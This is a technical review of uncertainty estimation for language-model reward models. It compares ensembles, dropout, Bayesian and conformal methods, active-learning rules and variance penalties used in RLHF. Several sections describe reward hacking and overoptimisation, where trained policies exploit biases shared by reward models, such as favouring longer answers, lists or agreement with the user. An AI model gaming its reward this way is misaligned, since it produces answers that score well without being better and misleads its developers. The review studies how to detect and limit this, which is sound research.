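The results table doesn't report the coverage or width of the intervals, so it doesn't show whether UARM's nominal 90% intervals contained 90% of the ratings. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that UARM improves calibration and reduces reward hacking, but the table includes no measure of either, and they leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

The setup lists VBLL, a Bayesian last-layer method, as a baseline, but the table has no row for it, even though it was the baseline closest to *RewardUQ*'s Bayesian head. The table also has no error bars, so it is unclear whether a lead of 0.016 on HelpSteer would remain after retraining.

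### Learning from 68 comparisons

Zhou and Biyik compared their subspace filter, PreferenceEKF, with four other methods: an ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation over the whole network, and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) on the last layer. MCMC here draws a long series of random samples from the posterior over the last layer's weights.

The data came from 12 simulated control tasks in the D4RL benchmark, such as making robots walk, twirling a pen with a robotic hand and steering through a maze. Each comparison was between two clips of 50 time steps. A program generated the labels by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the true total reward of each clip, so roughly 5% to 15% of the labels favoured the worse clip.

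Every method started with 8 labelled comparisons and then received 60 more. An "active" version chose the comparisons with the highest expected information gain, and a "random" version chose them at random. The researchers tracked the average log-likelihood on 3,000 test pairs, which is the negative of the log loss. They summarised each learning curve by its normalised area, so a method scores higher if it learns sooner. The table gives the average differences in this area over 12 seeds:

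| Method | Gain from active choice | Filter's lead when both choose actively |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace filter | 0.01 | – |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.25 |

The filter's lead over last-layer MCMC wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.064), and neither was its own gain from active choice (p = 0.077).

The filter leads the ensemble because it learns better from a few labels, not because it chooses better comparisons. Active choice improved the filter's result by only 0.01, so with random comparisons it would still be about 0.04 ahead of the active ensemble. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the methods that rely on gradient descent overfit the 8 initial comparisons, while the filter uses them only to build its subspace. The filter still led in a rerun without the initial comparisons, so this can't be the full explanation.

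The tuning may have favoured the filter too. The researchers searched over its noise settings, all of which strongly affected its performance. They describe no similar search for the dropout rate, which they fixed at 0.3, or for the Laplace prior.

### More samples and more computation

In the main experiment, the ensemble had 5 members while the other methods drew 100 samples each. Zhou and Biyik therefore repeated it with five samples for every method, and the filter still had the highest log-likelihood. This shows that the filter doesn't need 100 samples, but not how well a larger ensemble would do. A smaller experiment with three seeds varied the number of samples and measured the final log-likelihood:

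| Samples or members | Filter | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.52 | −0.77 |
| 30 | −0.27 | −0.46 | −0.70 |
| 100 | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.72 |
| 150 | −0.22 | −0.37 | −0.63 |

The ensemble trails the filter by 0.30 with 5 members, 0.05 with 100 and 0.15 with 150, so much of the filter's lead in the main experiment may come from the small size of the ensemble. Dropout had a lower log-likelihood than a model that gives every pair even odds (−0.69) at four of the seven sample sizes tested.

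However, large ensembles take a lot of compute to train, and the filter is fast. An active run took about 12 minutes with the filter, 355 with Laplace and 780 with last-layer MCMC. Even the five-member ensemble took about five times as long as the filter. When the researchers cut the other methods' training to match the filter's compute, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to converge. The filter and last-layer MCMC still predicted preferences well.

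One of the additional experiments is closer to how developers build language reward models. Zhou and Biyik fine-tuned a pretrained image-recognition backbone on 150 comparisons, froze it, and applied the filter to a small reward head. Over three tasks, the filter did about as well as the ensemble, and dropout did worse. The filter lost its advantage over the ensemble in the experiment that most resembles training small heads on a frozen backbone.

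### Two calibration scores, two winners

The filter had the lowest ECE, but the active ensemble had the best Brier score. According to the chart's caption, these results cover one walking task and three seeds, although the appendix lists the chart among those that combine all 12 tasks. With only three seeds, small differences in either score could easily be due to chance.

How the researchers stored the pairs may also affect the ECE. The preferred clip always comes second, so an ECE based on the predicted probability that the second clip wins would tend to give overconfident models better scores. An ECE based on the probability of whichever clip the model favours would work as intended.

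The paper doesn't state which calculation it uses, but its reliability diagrams cover only half the range of probabilities, which is consistent with the second. The ensemble's better Brier score doesn't depend on which calculation was used.

### Policies that came out alike

Zhou and Biyik also used the learned rewards to train control policies on recorded data. Averaged over the 12 tasks, the policies performed similarly regardless of which method supplied the rewards, and they matched or fell slightly short of policies trained on the true rewards. Policies trained with dropout's rewards were competitive even though dropout predicted preferences poorly.

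The benchmark may be partly responsible. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced the true rewards with zeros or a constant in 17 D4RL tasks. In 12 of them, the resulting policies lost less than 20% of their performance by the paper's measure. On one running task, training with the true rewards produced a score of 4,138, and training with every reward set to zero produced 3,830. If the recorded behaviour is good, a learning algorithm can do well by imitating it.

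This probably doesn't fully explain Zhou and Biyik's result. They used a different learning algorithm, and they report that in most of their tasks, policies trained on the true rewards set an upper limit on performance and policies trained on all-zero rewards set a lower limit. The rewards therefore made some difference, but the choice of uncertainty method made little.

### Earlier tests on games and robots

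Shin and colleagues also compared ensembles with dropout on the five tasks where the reward mattered most. Each method chose which clips to compare, and the researchers then trained policies on the learned rewards. In the table, 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true rewards and 0 is the score of a random policy:

| Task | Random choice | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
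| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 88 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 53 |
| Running | 96 | 114 | 84 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 86 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 105 | 49 |

Dropout did worse than random choice on four of the five tasks, and on all five when comparisons were chosen by information gain instead of disagreement. According to the paper's discussion, ensemble disagreement beat random choice on every task, but random choice scored higher in the table on merging traffic. Each score is an average of only three seeds.

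*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on Bayesian reward models for control, used MCMC on the last layer of reward models for Atari games. In the shooting game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had an average predicted return of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four ordinary policies. But its 5th percentile under the posterior was −1,557, while the ordinary policy's was 31.5. The posterior therefore made it possible to detect that the do-nothing policy's high predicted return came from an error in the learned reward.

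The same check was misleading in the game Breakout. A policy that scored 401 points had a 5th percentile of −370, while one that never released the ball and scored nothing had a 5th percentile of 1. The best demonstration in the training data scored only 32, so the good policy's play was unlike what the reward model was trained on. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked example from each policy and repeated the inference, the 5th percentiles became 289 for the good policy and −13.5 for the idle one.

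### Leaderboard models without an uncertainty method

The RewardBench 2 study by Thies and colleagues tests ordinary reward models. It covers every model on the leaderboard trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. It excludes two models trained by quantile regression and the benchmark's "Ties" category, in which several answers can be correct.

In the other categories, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones. The researchers convert the four rewards to probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. An answer's probability of being best is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the four exponentials. Rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The formula in the paper's appendix omits the exponentials. Without them, the last answer in this example would have a probability of −0.5, so the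 code presumably includes them.

The link between better calibration and higher accuracy was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, it was strongest for safety and for "Focus", which tests whether a model can detect off-topic answers. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in these categories, whereas a small mistake can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

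The link could also arise without any difference in how well the models estimate their own uncertainty. Suppose two models always assign a probability of 0.95 to the answer they rank highest. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, these probabilities are too high by 0.15 and 0.35. The more accurate model is better calibrated only because it makes fewer errors. A new uncertainty method can lower the ECE in the same way, so evaluators need to check whether it has improved the uncertainty estimates or only the rankings.

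These ECE values aren't directly comparable with those in *RewardUQ*, because the study pools the predictions for all four answers. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.90 and splits the rest equally, and the top answer is correct 70% of the time. The top answer's probability is too high by 0.20, and the other three are too low by 0.067 on average. The ECE averages these errors over the four answers, which gives 0.10. The same 0.20 error would give an ECE of 0.20 on pairs, with each pair entered in both orders.

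The study also doesn't describe any temperature scaling, so the scale of each model's rewards affects its ECE. Because these models don't produce intervals, the study can't show whether an uncertainty method would have identified their errors.

### Where the rankings agree

Ensembles beat dropout in most of the direct comparisons. They had a higher R² on all three of Pan and colleagues' datasets, had a higher log-likelihood in Zhou and Biyik's main experiment, and produced better policies on all five of Shin and colleagues' selected tasks when both methods used disagreement. One exception is PKU-SafeRLHF, where dropout had the lower squared error (0.073 compared with 0.110).

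*RewardUQ* seems to disagree, because dropout beat the head ensemble when training started from a generic language model. But its dropout method fine-tuned the whole backbone, while the ensemble trained only small heads, so the advantage may come more from fine-tuning than from dropout.

The comparisons also agree to some extent that Bayesian inference over the last layer is competitive with an ensemble. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most of *RewardUQ*'s settings. In Zhou and Biyik's experiment, the filter finished 0.01 ahead of active last-layer MCMC and 0.05 ahead of the active ensemble, which puts MCMC about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble. However, the Laplace approximation over the whole network did much worse than either, so the result doesn't extend to all Bayesian methods.

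Only Pan and colleagues tested conformal methods, so there are no other results to compare with theirs. UARM and PreferenceEKF each outperformed the other methods in the paper that introduced them, where the researchers had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. *RewardUQ* and the leaderboard study introduced no new uncertainty method, so this incentive was absent.

The studies don't share a common measure, so their results can't be combined into one ranking. Log-likelihood scores a single probability for each pair, R² on the most certain half depends on which answers the method selects, and *RewardUQ*'s ranking score depends on the width of the intervals. A method could improve on one of these without improving on the others.

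The amount of data differs just as much. Zhou and Biyik's methods learned from 68 comparisons, while *RewardUQ*'s smallest training set has about 62,000. With so few comparisons, a method can outperform others mainly because it avoids overfitting. This may be why the filter won, and its advantage could disappear with 900 times as much data.

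## Does disagreement among reward models reveal their errors?

An ensemble's disagreement is worth measuring only if it is larger where the ensemble is wrong. Few comparisons check this, because the true preference probabilities are unknown. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found a way to check it, and disagreement was weakly related to error.

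Each ensemble member was a pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, fine-tuned to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people had preferred. All members started from the same pretrained weights, but each had its own randomly initialized final layer and trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

The first experiment tested active learning. A program drew 16 comparisons at random, obtained the human label for the one on which the ensemble members' preference probabilities varied most, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were not significantly more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection rules did no better.

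This result had several possible explanations. Disagreement might be a poor measure of the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, the selection rule might have used a good measure badly, or all the comparisons might have been about equally informative. Gleave and Irving designed another test to find out which explanation was right.

### Measuring error against an oracle

Because a single human label can't show how wrong a predicted probability is, Gleave and Irving replaced the annotators with a model whose probabilities they could read:

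1. Train one reward model, the oracle, on the full set of human comparisons.
2. Treat its probabilities as the truth, and draw artificial labels from them. If the oracle gives answer A 0.70, A wins the label 70% of the time.
3. Train an ensemble on a subset of the comparisons with these labels.
4. For each test pair, measure the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its probabilities and the oracle's. This is zero when they match and grows as they move apart.
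5. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between this error and the variance of the members' probabilities.

The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and rose to 0.36 with 42. If the data are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.36 means that when two pairs are chosen at random, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Poor uncertainty estimates therefore probably explain much of why active learning failed.

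Gleave and Irving suggested that an ensemble of thousands might be good enough. That looks optimistic, because adding members only makes the estimate of the same spread more precise, and with 42 members that estimate is already typically within about 11%.

The oracle test may even make the ensemble look better than it is. It treats the oracle's scores as correct, so if the oracle and the ensemble both overrate long summaries, the test doesn't count that as an error. The test also covers only summaries, and the reward models agreed with human annotators just 61% to 65% of the time.

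### Good calibration, poor uncertainty

The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with more parameters and more data. This doesn't conflict with the weak correlation, because the ECE uses only the average prediction, not the disagreement among the models.

Suppose an ensemble compares 300 pairs of answers and gives the higher-scoring answer in each pair a 0.70 probability of being preferred. The true probability is 0.50 in 100 pairs, 0.70 in another 100 and 0.90 in the rest. The higher-scoring answer is preferred about 210 times, or 70%, so calibration is perfect, yet 200 of the 300 predictions are off by 0.20. To reveal these errors, disagreement among the ensemble's members would have to be high on those 200 pairs and low on the other 100. If every member gives 0.70 for every pair, disagreement is zero on all 300.

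### Does shared pretraining make the members alike?

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, but they did not test this. Eisenstein and colleagues came closest to testing it a year later, with 25 reward models per task and size, only some of which shared a pretraining seed.

On ordinary test pairs, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation below one percentage point on the summary and chat tasks. They differed far more in best-of-n sampling. The table shows how often two models picked the same answer:

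| Task | Parameters | Answers per prompt | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 770M | 64 | 55% | 26% | 2% |
| Summaries | 3B | 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |
| Helpful chat | 770M | 32 | 51% | 32% | 3% |
| Helpful chat | 3B | 32 | 47% | 35% | 3% |

The scores the models gave each other's choices matter more, because they show whether a second model's scores would reveal the first one's mistakes. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 higher than a random summary. This gain was 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 76% as large when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. If the 24% shortfall is mostly error, an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would detect less than half as much of it as an ensemble of separately pretrained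 models.

So shared pretraining does make reward models alike. The other half of the conjecture is that separately pretrained models disagree more on the answers they score less accurately, and Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test that.

The best evidence on that half of the question comes from ordinary language models. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) treated a stronger language model's next-word probabilities as correct and compared them with those of groups of two or three smaller models. In three families whose members differed only in their random seed, disagreement explained 27% to 35% of the variance in error at the largest size tested, while the entropy of a single model's prediction explained 12% to 27%.

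Squaring Gleave and Irving's best correlation gives 13%, and they needed 42 members to reach it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one concerns summaries and ranks and the other next words and raw errors, but they differ in the direction the conjecture predicts. A fourth family reached 54%, but its oracle belonged to the same model generation as one of the two members, which could inflate the result.

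Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how much disagreement models lose when they share part of their training. They trained small character-level models of up to 170 million parameters that shared the first part of their training and then saw the remaining data in different orders. According to their fitted curve, sharing half the training removes about 63% of the disagreement found between independent models. Two LoRA adapters added to the same frozen model after 62.5% of the training kept only 9% to 18% of the disagreement, compared with 25% to 38% when all the weights kept training. Reward-model ensembles usually share all of pretraining but then learn a new task, so these percentages may not apply to them exactly.

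### An error that every member shares

Separate pretraining does not remove every shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against individual ensemble members and against the whole ensemble. About 8% of the chat answers in the preference data were formatted as lists, and the share rose to roughly 50% after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

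The paper concludes that all the members agreed these changes were improvements. This slightly overstates the result for lists, where the paper reports the rise to about 50% for three of the five members. For the other changes, the members did move together.

Some of these habits come from the preference data that every member learns from. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones, so reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

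Suppose five reward models have all learned to add 1 point for every 100 extra words. In each comparison below, answer A is slightly worse than answer B. The true reward gap is −0.5, so annotators would choose A 38% of the time. The members also make small errors of their own, which add −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 to the gap. Only the length of A changes:

| Extra words in A | Average predicted probability that A wins | True probability | Error | Standard deviation of the members' probabilities |
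|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.074 |
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.047 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.004 |

The members' probabilities disagree least on the pair where they are most wrong. The spread of their reward gaps is 0.32 in every row, but the sigmoid flattens near 1, so the shared bias moves the probabilities closer together. An active learner that used this disagreement would select the first pair for labeling, where the ensemble has nothing to correct, and skip the third. Using the spread of the reward gaps instead would not help much, because it is the same for all three pairs.

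Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into formulas. Suppose each of K members has an error c + u, where c is the same for all of them and u is its own, independent of the others. Then

variance of the ensemble's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/K

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (K − 1)/K

Here disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' rewards from their mean. The shared error c appears only in the first formula. Adding members reduces the part of the error that disagreement can detect, but it doesn't reduce c.

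They also prove that no formula could find c from the rewards alone. If the long answers were really 2 points better than we thought, and every member's error on them were 2 points lower, the members would report exactly the same rewards. Telling the two cases apart takes outside evidence, such as new human labels or mathematics problems with checkable answers.

In a small audit with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. The true number could be higher than 1.5, because they measured those errors against another reward model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error shared by all four.

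Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find a similar pattern in language models. Extrapolating their curves to a trillion parameters, they estimate that disagreement between ensemble members would account for 17% to 33% of the reducible error in the public model families. The estimate depends on how much of the loss is irreducible, which is unknown, but in their fits disagreement leaves most of the reducible error undetected.

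Mixing backbones from different developers in an ensemble should expose some errors that models with the same backbone share. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favour words about agency, while those built on Gemma favour words about communion, and traced both biases to the underlying language models. Adding Gemma-based models to an ensemble of Llama-based ones would therefore produce disagreement where the Llama-based models share a bias. Mixing is less useful against a bias that all the models have. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all five reward models tested favoured answers that agreed with the user, although this bias was much weaker in the four newer models than in the oldest.

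### Making LoRA adapters differ

If the members are too alike, developers can try to train them to differ. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a diversity term to the training of five LoRA adapters. This term pushes the adapters' weights in different directions, whereas *RewardUQ* keeps each member near its own random starting point.

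The method stacks the first of the two thin matrices from each of the five adapters into one tall matrix. It then rewards a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) relative to the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). For example, if two adapters each contribute a single row of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical (singular values 1.41 and 0) and 1.41 when they are perpendicular (both singular values 1).

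The results on held-out comparisons were as follows:

| Backbone | Reward model | Win rate | ECE as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, about 350M | Single, fully fine-tuned | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| OPT, about 350M | LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| OPT, about 350M | Diverse LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama 2, 7B | Single, fully fine-tuned | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Llama 2, 7B | LoRA ensemble | 71.0% | 0.496 |
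| Llama 2, 7B | Diverse LoRA ensemble | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The diversity term added nothing on the small backbone and one point on the larger one, and the table has no error bars. The ECE values aren't comparable with ordinary ones. Zhai and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the largest gap in the test set corresponded to 99% confidence, then binned the pairs by reward gap. If the gap is the preferred answer's reward minus the other's, nearly every bin contains only correct rankings or only wrong ones, so even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high ECE. Both columns describe the ensemble's average prediction, so neither shows whether disagreement among its members reveals errors.

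Changes in uncertainty during reinforcement learning provide better evidence. The ordinary LoRA ensemble's uncertainty rose sharply while the language model was still fairly close to its starting point (a KL divergence of up to about 50). This made it hard to distinguish good answers from the overoptimised ones that appeared between about 50 and 100. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually over the whole range, which makes it more useful as a warning. But KL divergence also rises as the language model moves away from its starting point, and developers can measure it without an ensemble.

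The way the adapters are trained also makes their disagreement hard to interpret. The loss, as printed, depends only on the average of the five rewards. With two members, for example, reward gaps of 4 and −2 have the same average, and so the same loss, as gaps of 1 and 1. The members can therefore disagree strongly about a familiar pair that the ensemble has learned well. Training each member to fit the labels separately avoids this problem.

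Different weights don't guarantee different predictions, either. Two adapters can use different features of the text and still both learn to score long answers higher. A more direct method is to reward the members for making different predictions. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this on their character-level models, disagreement more than doubled, but the members' own predictions got worse by nearly as much, and sometimes by more. Much of the new disagreement came from members becoming less accurate.

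### Does the 2022 result still hold?

As of December 2026, no one seems to have repeated the oracle test on a current reward model. Banerjee and colleagues found that their ten heads on a shared Gemma backbone disagreed on RewardBench, and took this as a sign of meaningful variation. Their result shows that the heads differ, but not that they differ where they are wrong.

The closest newer test is in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which trained two reward models with different seeds on labels from a "gold" reward model. It then measured the correlation between the two models' disagreement on each answer and the gold model's score for that answer. On ordinary answers from the starting language model, the correlation was −0.05, or almost none. On answers that a search procedure had produced to cause high uncertainty, it was −0.70, so answers with more disagreement tended to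 have lower gold scores.

This compares disagreement with the quality of answers, not with the reward models' errors, and a reward model may score a bad answer correctly. The search also widened the range of uncertainty, which tends to raise a correlation. But the pattern fits the other evidence. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more about a language model's summaries as reinforcement learning changed the summaries, and that disagreement grew more when the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Disagreement seems more useful for flagging unusual answers than for sorting ordinary ones.

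The 2022 result therefore probably still holds for ensembles that share one backbone and are used on ordinary answers, including the head and LoRA ensembles in *RewardUQ*. Testing this directly on the head ensembles would take little compute. A researcher could use a strong reward model as the oracle, draw new labels for UltraFeedback from its probabilities, train the heads on those labels and correlate their disagreement with their error. The oracle should come from a different model family than the backbone, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

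## Do better uncertainty scores lead to better results in use?

Researchers have tested uncertainty estimates for choosing which answers to label, training a language model against a reward, and deciding when to use a slower but better judge. But hardly any of these tests also report the ranking and calibration scores that *RewardUQ* uses to compare methods, so there is little evidence that better scores lead to better results.

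### Choosing answers to label

In the experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers to each of 32 prompts per round, and a selection rule picked two answers per prompt for labelling. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the annotators, and a small reward model trained on its labels. To measure progress, the researchers had the small model pick the best of 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts, then calculated how often the simulated annotators would prefer its pick to a single ordinary answer.

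They compared four rules:

- Passive sampling takes two answers at random.
- Boltzmann sampling favours answers with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair whose preference probability varies most across the ensemble's ten heads.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes its favourite answer, then repeats this until it has a second, different answer.

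Double Thompson sampling did best. With about 3,000 labels, it matched what passive sampling achieved with 30,000. Some of this reduction doesn't come from using uncertainty. Passive sampling collects labels on two random answers, which are rarely as good as the best of 100, so it provides little training data for ranking the answers that matter in the test. Boltzmann sampling fixes this without an uncertainty estimate, so it is the fairer baseline. Double Thompson sampling also beat it by a wide margin.

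Infomax did well at first but later fell far behind, although it used the same kind of ensemble. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it keeps using labels on answers already known to be poor. The selection rule can therefore matter as much as the quality of the estimates.

The ETH group's *ActiveUltraFeedback* reached the opposite verdict on double Thompson sampling. Thirty language models answered about 60,000 prompts, and each rule chose two answers per prompt for a language-model judge to compare. A head ensemble on a Skywork backbone with 4 billion parameters supplied the uncertainty estimates. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model on each resulting dataset, once by DPO and once as an ordinary reward model. The table gives the gains in percentage points, on the average of four benchmarks for DPO and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model:

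| Rule | Answers it pairs | Uses uncertainty | Gain from DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | No | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best and worst | Highest and lowest after judging all 30 | No | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Those of a 32B and a 0.6B Qwen model, without judging | No | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Infomax | The pair with the widest probability bounds | Yes | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two with high randomly drawn rewards | Yes | 2.3 | 22.4 |
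| Reversed Thompson sampling | One with a high draw and one with a low draw | Yes | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the highest upper bound on one beating the other | Yes | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Infomax tests the uncertainty estimates most directly, because it ignores the predicted rewards. It did worse than random choice for DPO. For reward modelling it led by 1.9 points, just under the 2 points the researchers treat as significant. These results are consistent with the failed active-learning test of 2022. Melo and colleagues also note that earlier Bayesian attempts fell short of expectations.

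Double Thompson sampling may have failed here because it tends to pair two strong answers. Such pairs help a reward model find the best of 100 answers, which was the test in the Gemini experiments, but DPO seems to learn more when one answer is clearly better. With two other training algorithms, IPO and SimPO, double Thompson sampling did much better, though only with large datasets. The ETH version of the rule also draws a separate random reward for each answer from within its interval, which discards information about errors that the answers share. Dwaracherla and colleagues keep this information by letting one head score all the answers.

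The paper's main claim about saving labels rests on the two new rules, reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, which produced better DPO models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random choice did with 60,000. It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the uncertainty estimates. DeltaQwen did slightly better with no uncertainty estimate and no labels, so the main benefit may come from pairing a good answer with a bad one. A rule that paired the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards would show what the intervals add, but none of the rules does this.

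The reward-modelling gains also look less secure when the selection is repeated with five seeds. Reversed Thompson sampling averages 27.7 points and DeltaUCB 28.2, about the same as the 27.8 for random choice in the main table. The DPO gains fall only to 11.4 and 10.1, still far above random choice. Reward modelling needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full original dataset, so the saving there was much smaller. Selecting pairs this way saves labels but not computation, because all 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

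Every rule used the same head ensemble, so these results don't show whether a better estimator would save more labels. An incidental finding suggests caution about benchmark scores in general. A Skywork reward model beat the language-model judge on RewardBench 2, but using its scores as labels in early experiments produced significantly worse language models.

### Three ways to combine an ensemble's rewards

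When a language model trains against an ensemble, the ensemble has to return one reward per answer. Coste and colleagues tested three rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models score two answers:

| Answer | Five rewards | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.19 |
| B | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 |

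Averaging the scores selects B, although one model gives it a very low score. The other two rules are more cautious and select A. That choice avoids an error if the four high scores for B are wrong, but it rejects the better answer if the low score is wrong.

Coste and colleagues treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained ensembles of much smaller ones on its labels, flipping 25% of the labels in some runs. They combined each ensemble's scores using the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, only the mean still led to overoptimisation.

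In reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm for training language models, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Developers usually also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation with either cautious rule. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

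The variance penalty seems to work by keeping the language model near answers on which the reward models agree. With noisy labels, the ensemble's disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean reward, but only by about 20% when it trained with the penalty. The penalty can't help where all the reward models make the same mistake.

Coste and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but they found that most reasonable weights for the variance penalty worked about equally well. Doubling the weight has the same effect as doubling every variance, so an ensemble that gets the overall scale of its variance moderately wrong should still be useful, as long as it gives larger variances to answers whose reward estimates are less reliable.

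### Cheap ensembles judged by their results

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three ensemble designs by the quality of the answers they led to. GPT-4 judged those answers against an older model's. Each ensemble had three members built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. One design used separate reward models, another shared a trainable backbone between three linear heads, and the third gave each member its own LoRA adapter and head.

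Every design improved on a single reward model. Separate models and LoRA adapters did best in best-of-n sampling, and LoRA adapters did best in PPO. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 (±0.12) and the linear heads 4.20 (±0.10), so the difference could be chance. The table with these scores also lists a PPO score for separate reward models, but the paper says these took too much memory to run with PPO, so that row may be mislabelled.

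Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the ensemble's mean reward made no significant difference. The ensembles helped because averaging made the rewards more accurate. A developer who saw only the improvement over a single model could easily and wrongly credit it to the uncertainty estimate.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also tested three linear heads on one backbone. The heads reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model, and Zhang and colleagues describe their performance as similar to a full ensemble's. Neither paper's comparison uses a calibration score, so we can't tell from either one whether the better-calibrated design gives better answers.

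### How large should the penalty be?

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the size of the penalty instead of tuning it. Let τ be the weight of the KL penalty, and let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for an answer. Imagine an adversary who replaces p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, but pays τ times the KL divergence between Q and p for doing so. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

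cautious reward = −τ · log(average of exp(−r/τ) over p)

If p is a Gaussian with mean r̄ and standard deviation s, the average inside the logarithm equals exp(−r̄/τ + s²/(2τ²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −τ gives

cautious reward = r̄ − s²/(2τ)

As τ grows, the penalty vanishes, leaving only the mean. As τ approaches zero, the general formula gives the lowest plausible reward, which for an ensemble is the minimum across its members. The three rules are therefore versions of one formula under different assumptions.

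With a Gaussian, τ fixes the weight on the variance, so that weight can't be tuned separately to correct for an error in the standard deviation s. If τ is 0.5 and the true standard deviation is 0.5, the penalty should be 0.25. A model that reports half the true standard deviation applies a penalty of only about 0.06, because the penalty is proportional to the square of s.

Small ensembles make large errors of this kind by chance. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of an estimate from five members at 71% for the variance and 35% for the standard deviation. Changing the penalty's weight can't correct these errors, because the estimates are too high for some answers and too low for others. Reinforcement learning can make the errors worse, because the same five models score every answer and the language model can learn to write the kind of answer on which they happen to agree.

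The Gaussian formula can fail even with the right variance. Answer B above has a sample variance of 1.25. With τ = 0.5, the Gaussian formula gives it a cautious reward of 1.25, and the general formula gives 1.29. With τ = 0.1, the general formula gives 0.66, but the Gaussian formula gives −3.75, far below any reward the five models assigned.

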